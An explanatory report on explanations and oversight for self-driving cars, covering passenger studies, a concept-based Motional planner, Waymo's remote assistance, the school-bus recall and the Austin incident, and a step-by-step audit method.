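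In this study, an explanation is "accurate" if it fits the scene. If a car braked for a wet road but its explanation was "because the light is red", the explanation would count as accurate as long as the light was red. The study shows that people respond badly to implausible explanations, but it can't show whether they would notice a plausible one that is unfaithful.

Vague wording can hide errors that specific wording would expose. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. On one ride, the car used general words such as "vehicle" and "road user". On the other two, it used specific words but made mistakes, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist, in 1 of 22 messages on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. The mistakes never affected the driving. Passengers could press a button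 whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

They pressed it 2.26 times on average with vague messages, 1.64 times with specific and mostly correct ones, and 4.90 times when half the messages were wrong. Anxiety, in the same order, was 2.81, 2.79 and 3.93 on a seven-point scale. An earlier study, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), found that specific wording did not significantly affect anxiety or perceived safety but made people more inclined to take over.

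This finding could tempt a company whose car often misidentifies things to keep passengers calm by having the car say "vehicle" for everything, which is much cheaper than improving its perception.

### When the car itself fails

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied failures in which the car misses a hazard and gives no warning. Each of the 48 drivers went through six such failures in a simulator. A quarter of the drivers had no added display, and the others saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line for its planned path, or both. During a failure, the box around the hazard could be missing or the green line could run straight through the hazard, so an attentive driver could see that something was wrong.

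On a seven-point scale, drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display. The planned path raised trust by 15.5 points and the combined display raised it by 20.8, on a scale where the average rating was 46. The displays that showed the car's intentions raised trust even though drivers gave these ratings right after each failure.

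Drivers took over in time in about 85% of cases, and none of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether they did. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, since only 12 drivers used each display. Wang and colleagues found that drivers with higher awareness took over more successfully, and they suggest that displays may help by raising awareness. However, drivers answered the awareness questions after the event, and those who had just avoided a crash may have rated themselves more generously.

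The best evidence that an explanation can expose a fault comes from a real car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, modified a planner from the driverless-car company Motional that scores 146 candidate paths and picks the best. Their version has to score each path through a short list of named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist":

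$$\hat{\tau}=\arg\max_{\tau_i} R'(C(z_i))$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's internal description of the scene and path $\tau_i$, $C$ turns $z_i$ into concept values, and $R'$ computes the score from those values alone. The dashboard shows the chosen path's concept values as percentages. Unlike the 2018 sentences, these values are used to choose the path.

On a closed course, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. The car still stopped in the same place after the team removed the cone.

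In another test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but its "close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1%. The driver noticed the low reading and began switching on the self-driving mode at lower speeds. The team later found that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car, so the fault showed up in the reading but not in the car's behaviour.

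This evidence comes from a few cases with one experienced driver, and a third case used a variant whose concepts had no influence on the driving. The concept names are also unreliable. Average precision was 23%, so the concepts the network reported usually didn't match the scene. A reported concept can still have helped cause the decision, but "approaching stopped vehicle" may be a poor name for what the network was responding to.

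Kenny and colleagues then showed videos of the three cases to 120 people online. Half saw the concept explanation, and half read only that the car had learned from human drivers. Those who saw the explanation agreed less with the safety driver's original, mistaken belief, averaging 3.37 out of 7 compared with 5.46 for the others. The explanations changed people's minds, but no group received a false explanation, which might have been just as persuasive.

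### Seconds in the car, hours at a desk

"Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.8 seconds to say at a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, and a car at 15 metres per second covers 42 metres in that time. Koo and colleagues' car began braking after about one second, so only "Obstacle ahead" would finish before the braking started. A passenger then needs more time to compare the sentence with the road, decide that it is wrong and act.

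An attention map is even harder to use at that speed. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study with image classifiers, notes that these maps can highlight what supports a prediction but can't show that evidence is missing. To tell from the map that the car has overlooked a pedestrian, a passenger would have to spot the pedestrian first and then notice that the map is dark there. The map adds little by then, because the passenger should already be telling the car to stop.

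Passengers probably need explanations that are short and easy to check against the view through the windscreen, such as a box around each person the car has detected. A box shows only that the car has detected someone, not that its planner will take that person into account. The Motional car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but its planner ignored the cyclist.

A developer with the log has hours instead of seconds. They can replay the scene, hide one object at a time or edit the written reasoning, and see whether the path changes. The safety driver's team was in between, since they could stop, move the cone and drive past again.

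### Earned trust and misplaced trust

Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that explaining critical decisions can significantly increase acceptance of self-driving cars. That is good if the cars deserve the trust. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports an encouraging case in which explanations designed around situation awareness helped drivers judge the car's behaviour accurately and raised their trust.

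How much an explanation $E$ should change someone's trust depends on how much likelier it is to come from a sound car than from a faulty one:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid E)}{P(\text{faulty}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{sound})}{P(E\mid\text{faulty})}$$

Suppose a passenger thinks there is an 80% chance that the car stops for red lights and a 20% chance that it is faulty and was only responding to the wet road. A mostly faithful explainer gives the reason "the light is red" 90% of the time for a sound car and 10% of the time for a faulty one. Hearing that reason should raise the passenger's confidence that the car is sound from 80% to 97%. Hearing "the road is wet" instead should lower it to 31%.

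If the explainer has only learned what onlookers say at red lights, both cars give the explanation "the light is red" equally often. Hearing it tells the passenger nothing about the fault, so confidence should stay at 80%. A passenger who can't tell the two explainers apart will probably become more confident either way. Kaufman and colleagues cite research on other AI systems in which non-experts tended to believe explanations even when they were wrong.

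To test this directly, researchers could use a car with a known fault, give some people faithful explanations and others plausible but unfaithful ones, and count the errors each group catches. The Motional car would have been a good test case because "Stopping for the cyclist" would have matched everything the safety driver could see, so the driver would have had no reason to slow down.

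## How are driverless cars on the road advised, audited and corrected now?

Driverless cars on public roads already receive advice, mostly from company staff rather than passengers. A Waymo robotaxi can send a question about an unclear scene to a remote assistant in an operations centre, who can answer it or suggest a path but does not steer. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was loading children.

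### What the car asks and what a person can answer

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and view a 3D drawing of what the car has detected. The car usually sends a specific question, such as which lane is closed when cones at a construction site form an unusual pattern. In harder cases, the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to consider.

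The question is also a small explanation, because it shows the assistant what the car is unsure about. The 3D drawing can reveal that the car has missed a pedestrian, but it doesn't show how much the detected objects affect the car's plan.

While it waits, the car keeps making its own decisions, and Waymo says it resolves most of these situations without help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the assistants' replies as advice that the system "can decide to use or reject". In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo can manage with so few because the assistants don't monitor the cars continuously. However, a car that makes a mistake without asking for help is unlikely to get any.

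That month, Senator Edward Markey asked self-driving companies how their assistants work. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied that the company's driverless trucks follow a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so. The companies differ mainly on whether a person can ever move the vehicle directly:

| Company | What the assistant can do | Direct control |
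|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck asks | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the car proposes | None |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | None |
| Waymo | Answer questions, or suggest a lane or path | Can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph; never used outside training |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, or nudge the car a short distance | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

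Senator Markey's office (2026) called the results "a patchwork of safety practices". In its reply, Waymo declined to say how often its cars ask for help or to describe incidents in which advice played a part, calling this confidential business information.

Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, disputes the distinction between advising and driving, arguing that providing even one input can make someone a driver. He also suggests that when a Waymo car requests help, it arguably drops for a few tens of seconds to Level 2, the level of automation at which a human must supervise. The Austin case gives this argument some support, since the car moved off after a one-word answer, although the assistant did not choose its speed or steering.

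### How this differs from the research models

In the 2019 Berkeley design, a person offers advice unprompted, and the network has no separate step for rejecting it. Waymo's car instead starts the exchange by sending a question about one thing, and it evaluates the answer before acting.

Waymo's assistants give both kinds of advice that the Berkeley group studied. They give stimulus-driven advice when they answer the car's questions about what is there, such as cones or bus signals, and goal-oriented advice when they propose a path.

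The car can check a proposed path more easily than a factual answer. In one case that Waymo described to Markey, the car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, a conflict its sensors could detect. When the car asks whether a bus's signals are active, its own evidence may be unclear, so it has less to check the answer against.

It should still combine the answer with that evidence, as a car should when a passenger says "go, it's clear". Suppose the cameras indicate a 90% chance that the signals are active. Suppose also that assistants answer "No" for 1% of buses with active signals and 99% of buses without them. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

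$$\frac{0.90\times0.01}{0.90\times0.01+0.10\times0.99}\approx 0.08$$

An 8% chance of illegally passing a bus that is loading children is far too high, so the car should stay where it is or ask again. If the cameras had indicated a 99% chance, it would still be 50% after a "No". Letting the car reject advice therefore protects people only if the car gives enough weight to its own evidence. Waymo does not specify this weight in its public descriptions.

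Each answer helps one car in one situation. To correct the whole fleet, Waymo changes the software or restricts where the cars drive. In a recall over closed freeway construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a software fix, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For cars that might drive into standing water, NHTSA lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as the interim remedy. These restrictions resemble observation-to-action rules, except that engineers impose them from outside instead of training a network to follow them.

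### The school-bus recall

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo explained in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that the new predictions could cause a car that had stopped for a school bus to classify itself as blocking the bus. The car would then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

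Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The Austin school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating during student pickup and drop-off. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to.

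On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to review whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when every affected car was supposed to have the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

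The later incidents show that the update did not end the problem, but they could outnumber the earlier ones even if the weekly rate fell. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the update, and 25 in the following 50 weeks, the rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 0.5 a week. The real rates are not public because NHTSA treats the total count as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), on the news blog Bot Mutiny. The blog also quotes Waymo as saying that it has had no citations since March.

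Waymo's overall safety record is much better than this case might suggest. In its letter to Markey, the company reported that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas over the cars' first 127 million driverless miles. That figure doesn't measure how the cars behave around school buses, because it doesn't count times when a car passes a bus without hitting anyone.

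### The January stop in Austin

In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of one incident that happened after the fix. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped to pick up students on an undivided street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The weather was clear and it was daylight.

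An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it, but there was no crash.

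The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Its account shows that the assistant answered before the car moved, but not that the car would have stayed if the assistant had said "Yes" or had not replied. The recall filing describes a different fault, in which the car moved off because its software classified it as blocking the bus. The NTSB's account does not indicate whether that happened here.

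The prompt's wording may have added to the risk of error. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could mean either that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. The NTSB does not say which the assistant meant.

Waymo told Markey that it immediately decertifies assistants who make mistakes and retrains them before they return to live work. It also said that TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audited its remote assistance programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. The audit covered training and daily operations, but checking whether a car gives an assistant's answer the right weight requires experiments on the car's software.

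### What investigators used as evidence

The NTSB reconstructed the January stop from video and the exchange between the car and the assistant. NHTSA based its recall query on the dates of incidents. Neither agency mentions an attention map or a reasoning trace in its published account.

NHTSA did ask Waymo for reasons, however. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, the agency asked for the following material on each incident:

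- video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it;
- video of any involvement by remote assistants;
- a rendering that shows the car's planned paths, its predictions for other road users, and their speeds;
- a "brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to the violation.

If the video and rendering weren't enough to fully interpret the car's behaviour, Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision. NHTSA also asked what criteria the car or an assistant uses to decide whether the car may proceed past a stopped bus. NHTSA asked for this almost six weeks before the January incident in Austin.

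The company writes the brief explanation afterwards, so it could be a rationalization, but investigators can check it against the planned paths and predictions. If Waymo says that a car moved to clear the way for a bus, for example, the rendering should show that the car predicted the bus was about to drive off or needed the space the car was in.

The explanation in Waymo's recall filing is useful because it implies what the fix should do. If all the incidents had happened because the cars were wrongly trying to avoid blocking the bus, a working fix should have stopped them. The later incidents mean that the fix was incomplete, that there were other causes, or both. NHTSA's query is meant to find out which.

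Waymo's engineers traced the fault to a change in how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. This suggests that their system still has some of the separate steps of the conventional design. The same fault would have been harder to locate in a single end-to-end network.

### What the law requires companies to record

In the United States, a standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but not traffic violations that don't involve a crash. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's report under the order led NHTSA to open an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), within days. The school-bus investigation began with media reports instead, and NHTSA's request to Waymo explicitly allows for incidents that were not reportable under the order.

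After an incident, NHTSA can demand records and explanations under federal law, with fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day and a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A recall report must also describe the defect and the remedy. NHTSA can use these powers to get an account of the car's reasons after something has gone wrong, but they don't require the car to record its reasons as it drives.

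European and UN rules specify more of what the vehicle must record. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires fully automated vehicles to record events including their requests to a remote operator and the operator's inputs. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping with a driver on board, requires dated and timed records of events such as switching the system on, asking the driver to take over, and detecting a collision. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. It leaves much of the detail about data to later regulations.

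The EU's list would have required the Austin car to record that it asked for help and that someone replied. Such a record would help establish the order of events but would not show how much the reply influenced the car.

### Auditing the Austin stop, step by step

Waymo could use the research methods to answer that question, and so could investigators if Waymo gave them access to its software. Most of the steps below involve changing an input and observing what the car does, so they would work whether the software is one network or several programs.

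1. **Collect the record.** Investigators gather the sensor data, the software version, the prompt, the reply, and what was on the assistant's screen, all on a common clock.
2. **Replay the stop unchanged.** The software should stop, ask and move off as it did in January. If it behaves differently, they need to find out why before testing anything else. If it uses random numbers, they repeat the replay with several seeds.
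3. **Change only the reply.** They run the scene with "No", with "Yes" and with no reply. Because the real car moved off, the recording can't show what would have happened if it had waited, so this step needs a simulator. The results would mean different things:

| After "Yes" | With no reply | After "No" | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Stays | Goes | The wrong answer released the car |
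| Stays | Goes | Goes | The car would have gone anyway, but the right answer would have stopped it |
| Goes | Goes | Goes | The reply made no difference |

4. **Test what the car had detected.** They erase the flashing lights, then the stop arms, then both, filling in a realistic background instead of black patches. If the car's estimate that the signals are active doesn't change, it had probably missed them. If the estimate falls sharply, the car had detected the signals and may have given the assistant's answer too much weight.
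5. **Remove the other traffic.** Four cars passed the bus before the assistant replied. If the Waymo car stays put once they are gone, it may have been treating other drivers' behaviour as evidence that the way was clear.
6. **Switch off the feature named in the recall.** If the car then stays where it is after a "No", the old fault may have played a part despite the fix.
7. **Test the assistant's side.** Other trained assistants see the same video and prompt without knowing what happened. If one in 50 answers "No", the mistake was probably an individual one. If 20 do, the prompt or the display is a more likely cause. Splitting the prompt into two questions would show whether its wording matters.
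8. **Check the explanation against the results.** If Waymo's explanation is that the car moved because of the assistant's answer, changing the answer in step 3 should have kept it in place. If the software writes a reasoning trace, investigators can edit that too and see whether the car's path changes.
9. **Test the fix on other buses.** The corrected software should stay stopped in incidents that engineers did not use to design the fix. It should also drive on normally when a parked bus has no active signals.

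Once the fix is on the road, investigators need to know how many stopped buses the cars meet as well as how many they pass illegally. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of such encounters for each vehicle. If the cars meet $n$ stopped buses without a violation, and the encounters are independent, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that its violation rate is below one in 10,000, the fleet would need about 30,000 encounters in a row without a violation. A software update that changed how the cars behave around buses would restart the count.
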